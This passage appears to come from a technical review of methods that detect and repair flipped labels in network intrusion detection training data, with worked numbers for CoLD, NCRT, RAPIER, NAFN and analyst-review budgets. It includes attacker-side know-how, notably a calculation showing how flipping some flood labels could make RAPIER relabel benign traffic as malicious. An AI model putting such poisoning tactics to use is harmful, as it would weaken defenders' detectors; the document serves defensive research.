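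CoLD still relies partly on the suspect labels. A mixture fitted without labels produces clusters but does not identify which one is "port scan", so CoLD trains the linear layer in step 4 on the given labels, including the flipped ones. If an attacker flips most of a class, the layer can learn to place that class with benign traffic, and all the subsets may then support the attacker's label.

The tests also used data that is easier than most real traffic. Yang and colleagues reduced the largest classes in CICIDS-2017 and dropped every class with fewer than 1,000 flows, which left a dataset that was 32.5% benign. They call it highly imbalanced because its Gini coefficient, one minus the sum of the squared class shares, is 0.82, but a higher value means the classes are more balanced. Nine classes of equal size would give the maximum of 0.89, and the worked example, with 90% benign traffic,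 would score below 0.2.

### Whether CoLD needs its causal explanation

Yang and colleagues explain CoLD with a causal graph. In the graph, some features determine a flow's true class. Other features do not determine the class but do influence the wrong label, so a model trained on wrong labels learns a shortcut from these features to the label.

This does not match the experiments, in which Yang and colleagues changed labels at random within each class, so no feature influenced which flows received a wrong label. The graph would better describe an attacker who flips the labels of only those attacks that look most like benign traffic, or an analyst who mistakes them for it. Yang and colleagues' asymmetric noise includes neither case, although they call it a realistic adversarial scenario.

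The "causal divergence" is the share of votes against the given label, not an estimate of a causal effect. The method swaps features at random during training, but it does not measure how a swap changes the label or adjust for any confounder. The word "divergence" is also misleading, because if all four subsets assign a benign-labelled flow to "port scan", they agree completely and the divergence is 1.

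CoLD clusters several views of each flow and takes a vote, and these two steps explain everything it does. Yang and colleagues removed its components one at a time and found that each contributed to the result. This finding supports the design but not the causal account, because it would be equally true if that account were wrong.

### Relabelling a flow from its neighbours

CoLD discards flows with suspect labels, whereas Yao and colleagues try to give each flow a better label. Their first stage is the loss filter described earlier, which keeps the labels of the lowest-loss half of each class. The second stage assigns new labels based on similar flows.

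This stage measures similarity in two ways. One is the angle between two flows' learned features, the values that the network computes just before its final layer. The other is how the network's predictions for the two flows changed during the ten warm-up epochs. A correctly labelled port scan and a flipped one should both gain probability for "port scan" early in training. Yao and colleagues combine the two measures:

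- feature similarity = 0.5 × (1 + cosine of the angle between the learned features)
- total similarity = (1 − σ) × feature similarity + σ × (1 − d)

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and σ is 0.5. The published formula applies d directly to the changes in probability. Those changes sum to zero and include negative numbers, so they are not probability distributions, and anyone who implements the method has to convert them first.

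The method links each flow to its 100 most similar flows and gives it the most common label among them, ignoring neighbours whose labels the first stage discarded. Suppose a port scan's label has been flipped, and 50 of its 100 neighbours still have labels. If 44 of those labels are "port scan" and six are "benign", the method labels the flow "port scan" again.

Rare attacks can lose their correct labels in this stage. Of the 27 cross-site scripting flows in the corrected CICIDS-2017, the first stage would keep the labels of about 13. Even if the 100 nearest neighbours of one such flow include the 26 others, the remaining 74 must come from other classes. If those 74 are benign and half of them have kept their labels, about 37 benign labels outvote the 13 cross-site scripting labels. The method then relabels the attack as benign, even though its original label was never flipped.

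Yao and colleagues' data preparation can also make unrelated flows look alike. They replace each port number with its frequency in the training data, to avoid creating a separate feature for each of 65,536 ports. If one port appears only once, in a scan, and another appears only once, in legitimate traffic, both get the same value, and only the remaining features can distinguish the two flows.

*Gedss*, by Yao, Hou and colleagues, returns to prediction loss but computes it out of fold. It splits the data at random into two halves, trains one network on each, and uses each network to score the other half. Near-copies of a flow in different halves can still hide a flipped label. Like DivideMix, Gedss separates the scores with two Gaussians. The two networks then jointly assign temporary labels to the flows whose labels it rejects.

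Unlike DivideMix, Gedss changes the cutoff during training, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8. A low cutoff lets in more wrong labels, since at 0.2 a label with an 80% chance of being wrong still passes, yet the stated reason for starting low is to exclude as many wrong labels as possible. Hard classes have high losses and can drop out of the clean set, so Gedss trains on all the data from time to time, with a loss function that gives less weight to poorly fitting labels.

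### Separating wrong labels from hard samples

A flow may disagree with its neighbours because its label is wrong or because it is a hard sample, meaning a correctly labelled flow near the boundary between classes. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *NCRT*, try to distinguish the two by checking whether the neighbours agree with each other. For a flow with K neighbours and C classes in the data, NCRT computes

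- share of class j among the neighbours: p_j = (neighbours labelled j) / K
- normalised entropy = −(sum over classes of p_j × ln p_j) / ln C
- self-support = (neighbours with the same label as the flow) / K

The entropy is 0 if all neighbours have the same label and 1 if every class is equally common among them. If most neighbours share a label that differs from the flow's, NCRT treats the flow's label as wrong. If the neighbours' labels are mixed and few match the flow's, it treats the flow as hard and keeps the label.

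The table applies this rule to three flows with 20 neighbours each, in a dataset with 15 classes.

| Flow's label | Neighbours' labels | Normalised entropy | Self-support | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 18 port scan, 2 benign | 0.12 | 0.10 | Wrong label |
| Botnet | 8 benign, 5 DoS, 4 botnet, 3 port scan | 0.49 | 0.20 | Hard sample |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 benign, 1 cross-site scripting | 0.07 | 0.05 | Wrong label |

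If the third label is correct, NCRT makes the same mistake as the simpler neighbour vote. Its rule protects a rare attack among neighbours with mixed labels, but not an isolated attack surrounded by benign traffic.

Dividing by ln C also gives low entropy to neighbourhoods that are evenly split between two classes. If half the neighbours are benign and half are port scans, the entropy with 15 classes is only 0.26, even though this is the most mixed two classes can be. A threshold above 0.26 would treat such a neighbourhood as agreement. The defender therefore needs a low threshold to recognise hard samples between one attack class and benign traffic, which is also where an attacker's flips will be.

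NCRT is meant to use more neighbours in dense regions and fewer in sparse ones. It finds the distance from a flow to its m-th nearest neighbour, counts the flows within that distance, and sets

- K = K_base × (count for this flow) / (average count over all flows)

The paper's example has m = 10, a count of 18, an average of 12 and a K_base of 15, which gives K = 22 after rounding down. But the number of flows within the distance of the tenth neighbour is 10, or 11 counting the flow itself, unless several flows are at exactly the same distance. As published, the formula therefore gives almost every flow the same K. Exact duplicates are the main exception, and they would add more neighbours that repeat the same label.

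NCRT corrects the labels it flags as wrong by spreading labels through a graph that connects neighbouring flows. Each connection has a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. In each round, a suspect flow takes the weighted average of its neighbours' labels. NCRT then resets the flows it classes as clean or hard to their original labels, and repeats these steps until the results settle. For example, a suspect flow might be connected to two port scans with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 and to one benign flow with a weight of 0.5. Its new label is 75% "port scan" and 25% "benign", so NCRT relabels it as a port scan. However, if NCRT classes an attack mislabelled "benign" as a hard sample, it keeps resetting the flow to "benign", and that wrong label can spread to nearby suspect flows.

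### RAPIER and the density of benign traffic

*Low-Quality Training Data Only?* introduces RAPIER, a system that makes a stronger assumption about traffic. Normal activity is repetitive, so benign flows should form a dense group, while many different kinds of malware should scatter malicious flows widely. RAPIER uses only the labels "benign" and "malicious", and corrects them as follows:

1. Turn the lengths of each flow's first 50 packets into 32 numbers, using a network that trains without labels.
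2. Fit a density model to the flows labelled benign. The model gives a high value where such flows are packed closely together.
3. Take the half of all flows with the highest density. Among these, find the half with the smallest average distance to the others, and label them benign.
4. From the remaining flows, take an equal number that are farthest from this benign group, and label them malicious.
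5. Train seven kinds of classifier on these two groups, and use their combined prediction to label everything else.

Steps 3 and 4 each relabel a quarter of the data, and step 5 relabels the other half. The original labels matter only in step 2, where they determine which flows the density model trains on.

The evidence for the density assumption is a set of plots of 500 benign and 500 malicious flows from each of three datasets. The plots reduce the 32 numbers to a single value using t-SNE, a visualisation method that tends to even out differences in density. This makes them weak evidence about density in the original space.

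A flood attack directly tests the assumption because it can consist of thousands of near-identical flows. Suppose the training data contains 500 varied benign flows and 500 flood flows, and an attacker flips 100 of the flood labels to "benign". The density model then trains on 600 flows labelled benign. The 100 flipped flows lie at almost the same point, so if the model fits this peak, it assigns a far higher density there than anywhere else. All 500 flood flows, flipped or not, have nearly the same features, so they all receive this high density.

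The 500 flood flows then make up the densest half in step 3 because their distances to each other are close to zero, and RAPIER labels 250 of them benign. In step 4, the 250 flows farthest from this group are actually benign, but RAPIER labels them malicious. The classifiers therefore learn the two classes in reverse and label the other 250 flood flows benign. The attacker flipped 100 labels, and the correction raises the number of attacks labelled benign to 500.

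Without flips, the density model would never train on the flood. It would probably give those flows a low density, and RAPIER would work as intended. This is a calculation from the published steps rather than an experiment. A density model that smooths over the peak would behave differently. Varying the timing of the flood would not help the defender, because RAPIER uses only packet lengths.

Class balance also affects RAPIER, whose main tests used equal numbers of benign and malicious training flows. In the worked example of 100,000 flows, steps 3 and 4 would label 25,000 flows benign and 25,000 malicious. Only 10,000 flows are attacks, so at least 15,000 benign flows would be labeled malicious. The system also assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong, and it excludes attacks with the same distribution as benign traffic. It cannot simply be applied to an existing table of flow features.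 When its developers replaced the packet-length features with CICFlowMeter's, it detected no malicious flows.

### Distance from the centre of a class

MCRe, a method from 2023, also learns representations without labels but allows more than two classes. According to Yang and colleagues, it chooses reliable examples of each class and judges the labels of other flows by how far those flows are from the reliable examples. They object that it removes correctly labelled flows far from the centre of their class, which could again include the nightly backup. Reliable examples are also harder to find when many labels are wrong.

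*Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues, 2026) describes MCRe slightly differently, as a method that relabels flows according to the most similar class example, or prototype. It also mentions a 2025 method that chooses diverse prototypes from dense regions. This should help with classes that contain several kinds of activity, such as benign traffic.

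Their own system, NAFN, deals with attack classes that appear after a detector's first training and have only a few labelled flows. A single wrong label matters much more in such a class than in one with thousands of examples. Zhao and colleagues compared four ways to find wrong labels. Two look for outliers within the new class, and one looks for high loss early in training. The fourth, which they adopted because it was the most accurate and stable, uses prototypes:

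1. Start with the average representation of all flows in the class as its prototype.
2. Find the share 1 − ρ of the flows most similar to the prototype, and use their average as the new prototype. Repeat this several times.
3. Score each flow as (similarity to its own class's prototype) − (highest similarity to any other class's prototype).
4. Remove the share ρ with the lowest scores.

With ten flows in a new class and ρ = 0.3, NAFN recalculates the prototype from the seven closest flows and then removes three flows, even if all ten labels are correct. To make up for the loss, it generates artificial representations from the mean and spread of the remaining flows, adjusted with statistics from similar older classes.

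Subtracting the similarity to other classes works better than using distance alone, because an unusual flow far from every prototype can still score well if its own class is the closest. The repeated averaging also reduces the effect of wrong labels on the prototype, but only while most flows in the class are correctly labelled. If six of the ten flows belong to another attack, the prototype may end up representing that attack instead.

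NAFN is not designed for flips from "attack" to "benign". In the experiments, some flows from one new attack class are labelled as another. A new attack flow labelled "benign" would not be in any of the new attack classes, so the filter would never examine it. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the labels of older classes, including benign traffic, have been carefully checked, but a defender looking for flipped labels cannot rely on that.

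### What each method requires

Except for NAFN, these methods need no correctly labelled data from outside the suspect dataset, so they are easier to use but have no independent check on the labels.

| Method | Main assumption | Noise rate | Class balance | Trusted set | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLD | Parts of a flow cluster by true class | Not needed | Tested without classes under 1,000 flows | None | Must be known |
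| Two-stage method of Yao and colleagues | Similar flows share a true class | Not needed, but always discards half the labels first | Classes need well over 100 flows | None | Any |
| Gedss | Correct and wrong labels form two groups by loss | Not needed | Extra training on all data to protect hard classes | None | Any |
| NCRT | Neighbours share a true class | Not needed | Isolated rare attacks may lose their labels | None | Needed for the entropy |
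| RAPIER | Benign flows are dense and malicious flows scattered | Below 50% | Equal numbers of benign and malicious flows | None | Two |
| MCRe | Correctly labelled flows lie near reliable examples | Less reliable at high rates | May discard under-represented flows | None; it selects reliable examples from the suspect data | Several |
| NAFN | Most flows in a new class are labelled correctly | Share to remove set in advance | Same small number of flows per new class | Correct labels for all older classes | At least two, for the comparison |

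## Setting the threshold and handling flagged flows

With any of these filters, the defender has to decide how suspicious a label must be before the filter flags it, and what to do with the flagged flow. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe a filter as scoring each label and flagging those that score at or above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more flips but also flags more correct labels. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how rare the flips are.

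### Why rare flips lower precision

Suppose a filter catches 90% of flips and wrongly flags 2% of truly benign flows. In the worked example, the 92,000 flows labelled benign consist of 2,000 flips and 90,000 truly benign flows, so the filter flags 1,800 of each and has a precision of 50%. If the attacker had flipped only 200 labels, the filter would flag 180 flips and the same 1,800 benign flows, for a precision of 9%. With no attacker, it would still flag 1,800 benign flows.

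If s is the share of flips among the labels searched, r is the filter recall and f is the share of correct labels that the filter flags, then

- filter precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

To get back to 50% precision with 200 flips, the defender would have to cut f from 2% to 0.2%.

False alarms are a problem for deployed detectors too. *BARS* (2026) calculates that a 1% false-alarm rate on 10 million benign flows a day produces about 100,000 false alerts, far more than analysts can check. A label filter runs only once per training set, so a defender can accept lower precision from it, as long as wrong flags do little harm.

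### Rules for setting the threshold

A fixed-fraction rule flags a set share of the labels, starting with the highest scores. Pickler and colleagues set the share to the true noise rate to compare filters fairly. The number of flags then equals the number of wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal. No filter was best in every test on their image and tabular data. The most reliable score averaged a network's probabilities over all training epochs and then measured the margin between the given label and the most probable other label. Outside an experiment, the defender does not know the noise rate. A defender who assumes that 20% of the benign labels in the worked example are wrong will flag 18,400 flows, of which at most 2,000 are flips.

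A fixed-score rule flags every label whose score is above a chosen value, such as a loss of 3, which corresponds to the model giving that label a probability of about 5%. Cleaner data can therefore produce fewer flags. But the same loss means something different after five epochs than after fifty, so the defender has to choose the value again whenever the model, the features or the length of training changes.

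DivideMix fits a two-curve mixture to the losses, which gives each label a probability of being wrong, and the defender can flag labels whose probability is above 50%. The table compares the three rules. It assumes that the scores of benign flows and flips follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the fixed score gives the 90% and 2% rates stated earlier. Each cell gives the flips flagged, then the correct labels flagged.

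| Rule | With 2,000 flips | With 200 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 1,800; 1,800 | 180; 1,800 |
| Fixed fraction (the 2,000 highest scores) | 1,552; 448 | 180; 1,820 |
| Mixture (more than 50% likely to be wrong) | 1,401; 224 | 87; 21 |

Only the mixture becomes stricter when flips are rare. But these figures apply only if its fitted curves match the true ones. With only 200 flips, the second curve is more likely to fit unusual benign traffic instead of the flips.

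Using a 50% cutoff also means treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If flagging a correct label does harm *a* and leaving a flip in the data does harm *b*, the defender should flag a label when its probability of being wrong exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If missing a flip is nine times as harmful as flagging a correct label, the cutoff is 10%. At that cutoff, the defender would flag 1,764 of 2,000 flips, along with 1,419 correct labels.

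### Budgets for each class

A defender can also set a separate number of flags for each label. Yao and colleagues' rule of keeping the lowest-loss half of every class is an extreme case. In the worked example, it would discard 4,000 attack labels, all correct. If the attack labels include 190 web attacks, 95 of those would lose their labels.

Searching only the benign-labelled flows avoids this loss. It makes sense when the defender has reason to trust the attack labels, which means assuming that the attacker never relabels benign traffic as an attack or one attack as another. An attacker might relabel benign traffic as an attack to make the detector raise constant alarms about a legitimate service, until the operator switches those alarms off. A benign-only search can also miss honest errors, and would have missed all 9,103 attack labels that Engelen and colleagues moved to "Attempted".

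If the defender has to search the attack labels, capping the share of flows flagged in each class, for example at 5%, prevents the filter from emptying a rare class.

### Calibration on a trusted set

A defender with a trusted set can choose the threshold by its measured error rate, for example by flagging at most 2% of the verified benign flows. For a loss filter, the verified flows must be in the training data with the suspect ones. A neural network usually has higher losses on flows it has not trained on, so using held-out flows would set the threshold too high.

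Small trusted sets give only rough estimates. If the filter flags 20 of 1,000 verified benign flows, the true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be from 1.3% to 3.1%, or between about 1,200 and 2,800 wrong flags in the worked example. Zero flags among 150 verified benign flows would still be compatible with a rate of 2%.

The same measurement gives an estimate of the number of flips:

- estimated flips = (number of flags − f × labels searched) / (r − f)

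With 3,600 flags, the estimated number of flips is (3,600 − 0.02 × 92,000) / 0.88 = 2,000. The defender can estimate r by planting known flips. Even if r is exactly right, the estimate could range from roughly 900 to 2,700 because f is uncertain. With 200 flips, that range would include zero, so the defender could not tell from the number of flags whether anyone had attacked the data.

### Deleting flagged flows

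Deleting flagged flows is the simplest treatment, and each wrong flag removes a correctly labeled flow. Losing 1,800 of 90,000 benign flows matters little if they are a random sample, but a filter tends to flag unusual ones, such as the nightly backup. In a rare attack class, even a few wrong flags matter. Thirteen would remove almost half of the 27 cross-site scripting flows in the corrected CICIDS-2017.

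Deleting a flow whose label was flipped also discards its features. If an attacker flips 664 of the 738 botnet labels and the defender finds and deletes all 664 flows, only 74 botnet flows are left for training.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) tested deleting outliers as a defence against simulated attackers. Flipped labels did less damage than examples whose features the attacker could also design, but were harder to detect. On a set of e-mails, deletion had a limited effect, and a second defence performed worse on average than no defence.

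### Relabelling from nearest neighbours

Relabelling keeps the example and can repair a flip completely. But a wrong flag does more harm than it would with deletion, because relabelling turns a correct label into a wrong one. If the defender relabels all 3,600 flagged flows in the worked example as attacks, the data will have 11,600 attack labels, 16% of them wrong. The harm is greatest for rare classes. If 200 of the wrongly flagged flows receive a web-attack label, they will outnumber the 190 genuine web attacks.

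Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, proposed an early relabelling method that later neighbour-based filters resemble:

1. For each example, find the k most similar other examples.
2. Find the most common label among them and the share of neighbours that have it.
3. If that share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise, keep its own.

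The filter was tested against label flips chosen by a simulated attacker, a test few filters in this field have faced. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. It tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on separate data. It then repeats the search for the next flip.

With 20 of 100 training labels flipped, the average error of a linear classifier rose to 2.8 times its clean value on breast-cancer diagnoses, 6.0 times on handwritten digits and 4.5 times on spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean value on the diagnoses and spam, and slightly above it on the digits. When no labels were flipped, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. Paudice and colleagues set η to 0.5 and chose k on 100 trusted examples. The best value of k was larger when more labels were flipped.

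This attacker tends to flip examples far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours have the correct label and a vote among them easily reverses the flip. It did not try to evade the filter, for example by flipping whole groups of similar examples. The tests also used small datasets, none of them network traffic, with two classes of fairly similar size.

*An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise* (Abrishami, 2022) tested the method on 20,000 flows from BoT-IoT, only 477 of them benign, with labels flipped at random. Over five rounds, the method changed an average of 383 correct attack labels to "benign" and 30 correct benign labels to "attack", and left 123 flipped attack labels uncorrected. If the noise rate was 30%, as in the accompanying examples, it corrected about 98% of the flipped attack labels, though Abrishami presents the errors as a weakness.

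However, at that noise rate the method wrongly changed about 9% of the correct benign labels but only 3% of the correct attack labels. Paudice and colleagues had expected similar shares. Benign traffic is the rare class in this dataset, whereas attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. Attack labels could therefore have the higher error rate there.

### Keeping flagged flows without a label

A defender can also remove the label and keep the features, as MORSE does. A wrong flag does less harm here than under the other two automatic treatments, because training may assign the flow its correct label again. The detector must be able to learn from unlabelled flows, which rules out an ordinary random forest. Rare attacks are still at risk, because the labels assigned during training, called pseudo-labels, are less reliable for small classes.

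Some systems try to return wrongly flagged examples to the training data. *SEI-SHIELD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies radio transmitters by small imperfections in their signals. It first discards examples whose labels do not match their neighbours'. Over several rounds, it then restores discarded examples based on the classifier's confidence and their similarity to the average of reliably labelled examples in the class. A rare variant of an attack would be hard to restore this way, since it may be far from the class average. An attack that an attacker has relabelled as benign could pass both checks and return with the false label if it closely resembles benign traffic. The paper's noise model is mainly symmetric, so it does not include such flips.

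### Asking an expert about selected flows

An analyst's time is the most expensive treatment, but a wrong flag does no lasting harm if the analyst recognises it. Zhao, Birke and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data*, compared expert review with deletion and relabelling in one system, RAD, which processes labelled data in batches. For network traffic, they used 11 equally common classes, 10 of them attacks on a smart thermostat:

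1. Train a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 6,000 flows with correct labels.
2. For each new batch of 300 flows, keep every flow whose label matches the network's prediction.
3. Keep any remaining flow whose label matches the nearest-neighbour prediction.
4. Ask the expert about the flows that both models dispute.
5. Retrain both models on the accepted and corrected flows, then take the next batch.

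A limited version queries at most 60 flows per batch. It alternates between flows on which the two models' probabilities differ most and flows for which both models spread their probability widely across classes. The table gives accuracy on 6,000 correctly labelled test flows.

| Treatment | 30% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 98.06% | 97.51% |
| Delete flows that the network disputes | 99.01% | 98.95% |
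| Restore or relabel flows using both models | 99.21% | 99.07% |
| Ask about 60 random flows per batch | 98.85% | not tested |
| Ask about up to 60 selected flows per batch | 99.68% | not tested |
| Ask about all flows that both models dispute | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| All labels correct | 99.83% | 99.83% |

The choice of questions mattered more than their number. Random questions gave a worse result than deletion without an expert, while selected questions came close to the result with perfect labels. The limit was 5,400 questions over 90 batches, fewer than the roughly 8,100 wrong labels. Selected questions gained only 0.67 percentage points over deletion, or about 40 test flows, on data where even an unfiltered detector was 98% accurate.

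In a second test, on computing jobs that failed or finished, relabelling made more data available but left it less clean. Zhao, Birke and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to both models making the same wrong prediction. They tested only symmetric noise, used an expert who never made a mistake, and started their main system from a large, correctly labelled batch. The versions with an expert depended much less on the size of that batch.

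Abrishami's own framework does not need a clean first batch. It starts from a decision tree, which groups the flows by testing one feature at a time. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (Ghosh, 2016) shows that many such trees withstand symmetric noise if each node contains enough examples. With two classes and a noise rate e, the noise multiplies the measured benefit of every split by (1 − 2e)², at least for the common Gini measure. At 20% noise the factor is 0.36, so the best split is still the best. Flips from "attack" to "benign" alone do not reduce every split's benefit equally, so this argument does not cover them.

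The framework treats labels in the minority within a leaf as suspect, then works as follows:

1. Train a forest of 500 trees on the flows whose labels are in the majority in their leaf.
2. Let the forest vote on each suspect flow, and send those with the closest votes to an expert.
3. Add the expert's answers to the training data and repeat, accepting less close votes each time, for five rounds in all.
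4. Give every suspect flow that the expert has not seen the majority label of its leaf.

Abrishami tested it on 100,000 flows from smart-home devices, 27% of them benign. A version that requires less expert review runs a single round and sends the expert only the suspect flows whose existing label the forest supports. The table gives the number of flows reviewed, then the number of wrong labels left.

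| Labels flipped at random | Five rounds of review | One round of review |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,268; 106 | 143; 355 |
| 20,000 | 3,721; 345 | 132; 723 |
| 40,000 | 7,547; 1,282 | 44; 2,347 |
| 45,000 | 9,501; 3,240 | 47; 5,279 |

Most of the cleaning came from automatic relabelling. At 20,000 flips, the five-round version needed 3,589 more reviews than the single-round version to avoid 378 more errors, about nine reviews per error. The extra reviews mostly prevented correct labels from being changed. The five-round version introduced 126 new errors, compared with 503 for the single round.

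The framework can mishandle rare attacks. By the fifth round, the expert reviews every suspect flow except those on which all 500 trees agree. If a few cross-site scripting flows fall into a leaf of mostly benign traffic, they become suspects, and the forest trains without them. All the trees may then vote "benign" on these flows, and if they do, the framework removes the correct attack labels without review.

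*Datasets are not Enough* describes a remedy used in some designs for labelling in general: combining questions about uncertain examples with a search for rare categories, so that the expert sees members of every attack family. To find flipped labels, the defender could reserve part of the review time for flows that the filter flags as possibly belonging to a small attack class.

### An analyst budget for the worked example

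Suppose an analyst needs three minutes to check a flow. Reviewing all 3,600 flags in the worked example would take 180 hours, or six minutes for each flip found. If the data had only 200 flips, reviewing the 1,980 flags would take 99 hours, or 33 minutes for each flip found.

Now suppose the defender has 40 hours, enough for 800 reviews, and the analyst is always right. The table below uses the same bell curves as before. "Relabel" means changing the label to "attack" without review.

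| Plan | Hours | Flips corrected | Correct labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel all 3,600 flags | 0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Review 800 flags chosen at random | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| Review the 800 highest scores | 40 | 786 | 0 |
| Relabel the 918 highest scores, review the next 800 | 40 | 1,446 | 24 |
| Review all 3,600 flags | 180 | 1,800 | 0 |

Reviewing the highest-scoring flows wastes the analyst's time because 98% of them are flips. In the fourth plan, the 918 flows that skip review are all at least 90% likely to be flips. The analyst checks the less certain flows below them, where a review is more likely to change the decision.

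Analysts can handle more flagged flows in the same time by reviewing them in groups. If one scanning tool generated 500 of the flagged flows, the analyst can inspect a few and decide about all 500. A mistake would then affect the whole group, so the analyst should inspect flows from different times and hosts.

### Choosing a treatment

The table below assumes that the defender searches only benign-labelled flows. "Large" means that at least 1,000 flows still carry the suspected attack class's label. The boundaries are judgements based on the calculations and experiments above, and nobody has tested them as a set. A defender who cannot estimate the noise rate should use the rows for under 1%, because their treatments do the least harm if most flags are wrong.

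| Flips among benign-labelled flows | Suspected attack class | Little or no review time | Time for several hundred reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Large | Remove the labels of the highest-scoring flows but keep their features | Review the highest scores first, because few flags are certain |
| Under 1% | Small | Remove the labels and do not relabel | Review these suspects before those of large classes |
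| 1% or more | Large | Relabel the highest scores and remove the labels of other flagged flows | Relabel the highest scores and review the uncertain flags |
| 1% or more | Small | Remove the labels and do not relabel | Review every suspect flow of the class |
| Any rate, but most of one attack class may be flipped | Any size | Do not rely on the filter for this class; obtain labels from an independent source | Label a new sample of the class by hand from recorded packets |

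## How much detection performance filtering recovers

Once the defender has dealt with the flagged flows, the next step is to train the detector again. A precise filter is of little use if the new detector still misses attacks, and a mediocre one may be enough if the detector tolerates the remaining flips. To measure the benefit, train one detector three times, on clean, corrupted and filtered labels, and compare the scores:

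- damage = clean score − unfiltered score
- share recovered = (filtered score − unfiltered score) / damage

In the thermostat experiment with RAD, 30% wrong labels reduced accuracy by 1.77 points. Deleting the flows whose labels differed from the network's predictions recovered 54% of that loss, and asking an expert about selected flows recovered 92%.

Few studies report all three scores for one detector. Many compare a filtered version of one model with an unfiltered version of another, which mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of the model. The most informative experiments add a filter to a detector and change nothing else. (All scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.)

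### Adding a filter to an existing detector

Yang and colleagues added CoLD to two systems, Flash and Argus, that look for intruders in a company's logs. Both turn the logs into a graph of computers, users and programs, and use neural networks to compute features from it. In this test, XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, used those features to recognise attacks. The data came from OpTC, a public set of enterprise logs, and the label errors were random. The table gives F1 scores.

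| System | 10% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 10% asymmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 93.57 | 79.49 | 94.08 | 85.15 |
| Flash with CoLD | 94.04 | 84.89 | 94.30 | 93.78 |
| Argus | 91.45 | 81.81 | 93.94 | 86.28 |
| Argus with CoLD | 93.73 | 87.83 | 94.70 | 93.51 |

CoLD helped far more at the higher noise rate. It raised Flash's score by 8.63 points when 40% of attack labels were flipped to "benign", but by only 0.22 when 10% were flipped. Increasing the flip rate from 10% to 40% lowered Flash's score by 8.93 points without CoLD and by 0.52 with it. There is no score for clean labels, so the share of lost performance that CoLD recovered is unknown.

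The reported gains under symmetric noise are probably too high. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of subset number and overlap for each system at 40% symmetric noise, and the table shows only the best score for each. Averaged over all nine combinations, the gain was 3.0 points for Flash, compared with 5.4 in the table, and 3.5 for Argus, compared with 6.0. The worst combination for Argus gained 0.01 points. A defender without clean test labels would not know which combination to pick. The gains under asymmetric noise depend less on this search, which used only symmetric noise, but they are reported without any measure of variation between runs.

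*Low-Quality Training Data Only?* contains a similar comparison for network flows. FS-Net, a neural network, classifies a flow by its sequence of packet lengths. The researchers trained it on 1,000 flows, half of them malicious, with 30% of the labels in each class flipped at random. Before retraining FS-Net, they cleaned the same data with either Co-teaching or Differential Training, a method from Android malware research that uses outlier detectors to find wrong labels and then corrects them.

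The table gives F1 for malicious traffic, averaged over ten training sets, with the standard deviation in brackets. The test data had ten benign flows for each malicious one, so a detector that classified every flow as malicious would score 17.

| Traffic | FS-Net alone | With Co-teaching | With Differential Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted DNS lookups, some hiding other data | 28 (4) | 23 (6) | 44 (3) |
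| The 2018 successor to CICIDS-2017, with added malware | 28 (4) | 71 (6) | 45 (4) |
| Same training data as the row above, DNS attacks added to the test | 39 (14) | 76 (6) | 64 (13) |

Co-teaching more than doubled the score on the second dataset but did nothing useful on the first. Differential Training helped on both, but it raised the score on the second far less than Co-teaching did. A defender therefore cannot assume that a filter that worked on one network's traffic will work on another's.

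### How much of CoLD's result comes from the filter

CoLD trains its own network without labels before it removes any flow, and that training may improve detection even if the filter does nothing. Yang and colleagues tested this by leaving out one part of CoLD at a time, with 40% symmetric noise. The table gives macro F1.

| Version | MALTLS-22 | CICIDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.82 | 98.52 |
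| Without removing suspect flows | 85.85 | 89.32 |
| Without the training that uses no labels | 84.67 | 91.08 |

Removing suspect flows raised CoLD's score by 6.0 points on MALTLS-22 and 9.2 on CICIDS-2017. With clean labels, CoLD scored 92.97 and 99.71, so the filter recovered roughly 84% and 89% of the points lost to flipped labels. These shares are approximate because CoLD also filters clean data, and an unfiltered version might score slightly differently with clean labels.

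On MALTLS-22, however, most of CoLD's advantage over an ordinary detector comes from parts of CoLD other than its filter. ACID, an intrusion detector with no defence against wrong labels, scored 61.71 under the same noise, and CoLD without its filter scored 24 points higher. On CICIDS-2017, ACID scored 88.01 and CoLD without its filter scored only about one point higher. Nearly all of the remaining gain there came from removing flows.

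Performance also depends on the settings. Yang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of subset number and overlap on MALTLS-22. Five scored below 85.85, the result without the filter, although the unfiltered version presumably had the best settings. They ran these tests only with symmetric noise, so they did not measure how much the filter itself helps against flips from "attack" to "benign" on either dataset.

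### How detectors fail as the flip rate rises

The damage grows slowly at first, then sharply, as more labels are flipped. On CICIDS-2017, ACID had a macro F1 of 99.27 with clean labels, 98.05 with 20% of attack labels flipped to "benign", 88.96 with 40% flipped, 24.29 with 50%, and 5.67 with 60%.

The collapse comes at the point where the flipped labels in each attack class start to outnumber the correct ones, so that the training loss favours calling the whole class benign. The scores show that this is close to what happened. If a share b of the test flows is benign, a detector that calls every flow benign has a precision of b and a recall of 1 on the benign class, and an F1 of zero on every other class, so

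- macro F1 = [2b / (1 + b)] / number of classes

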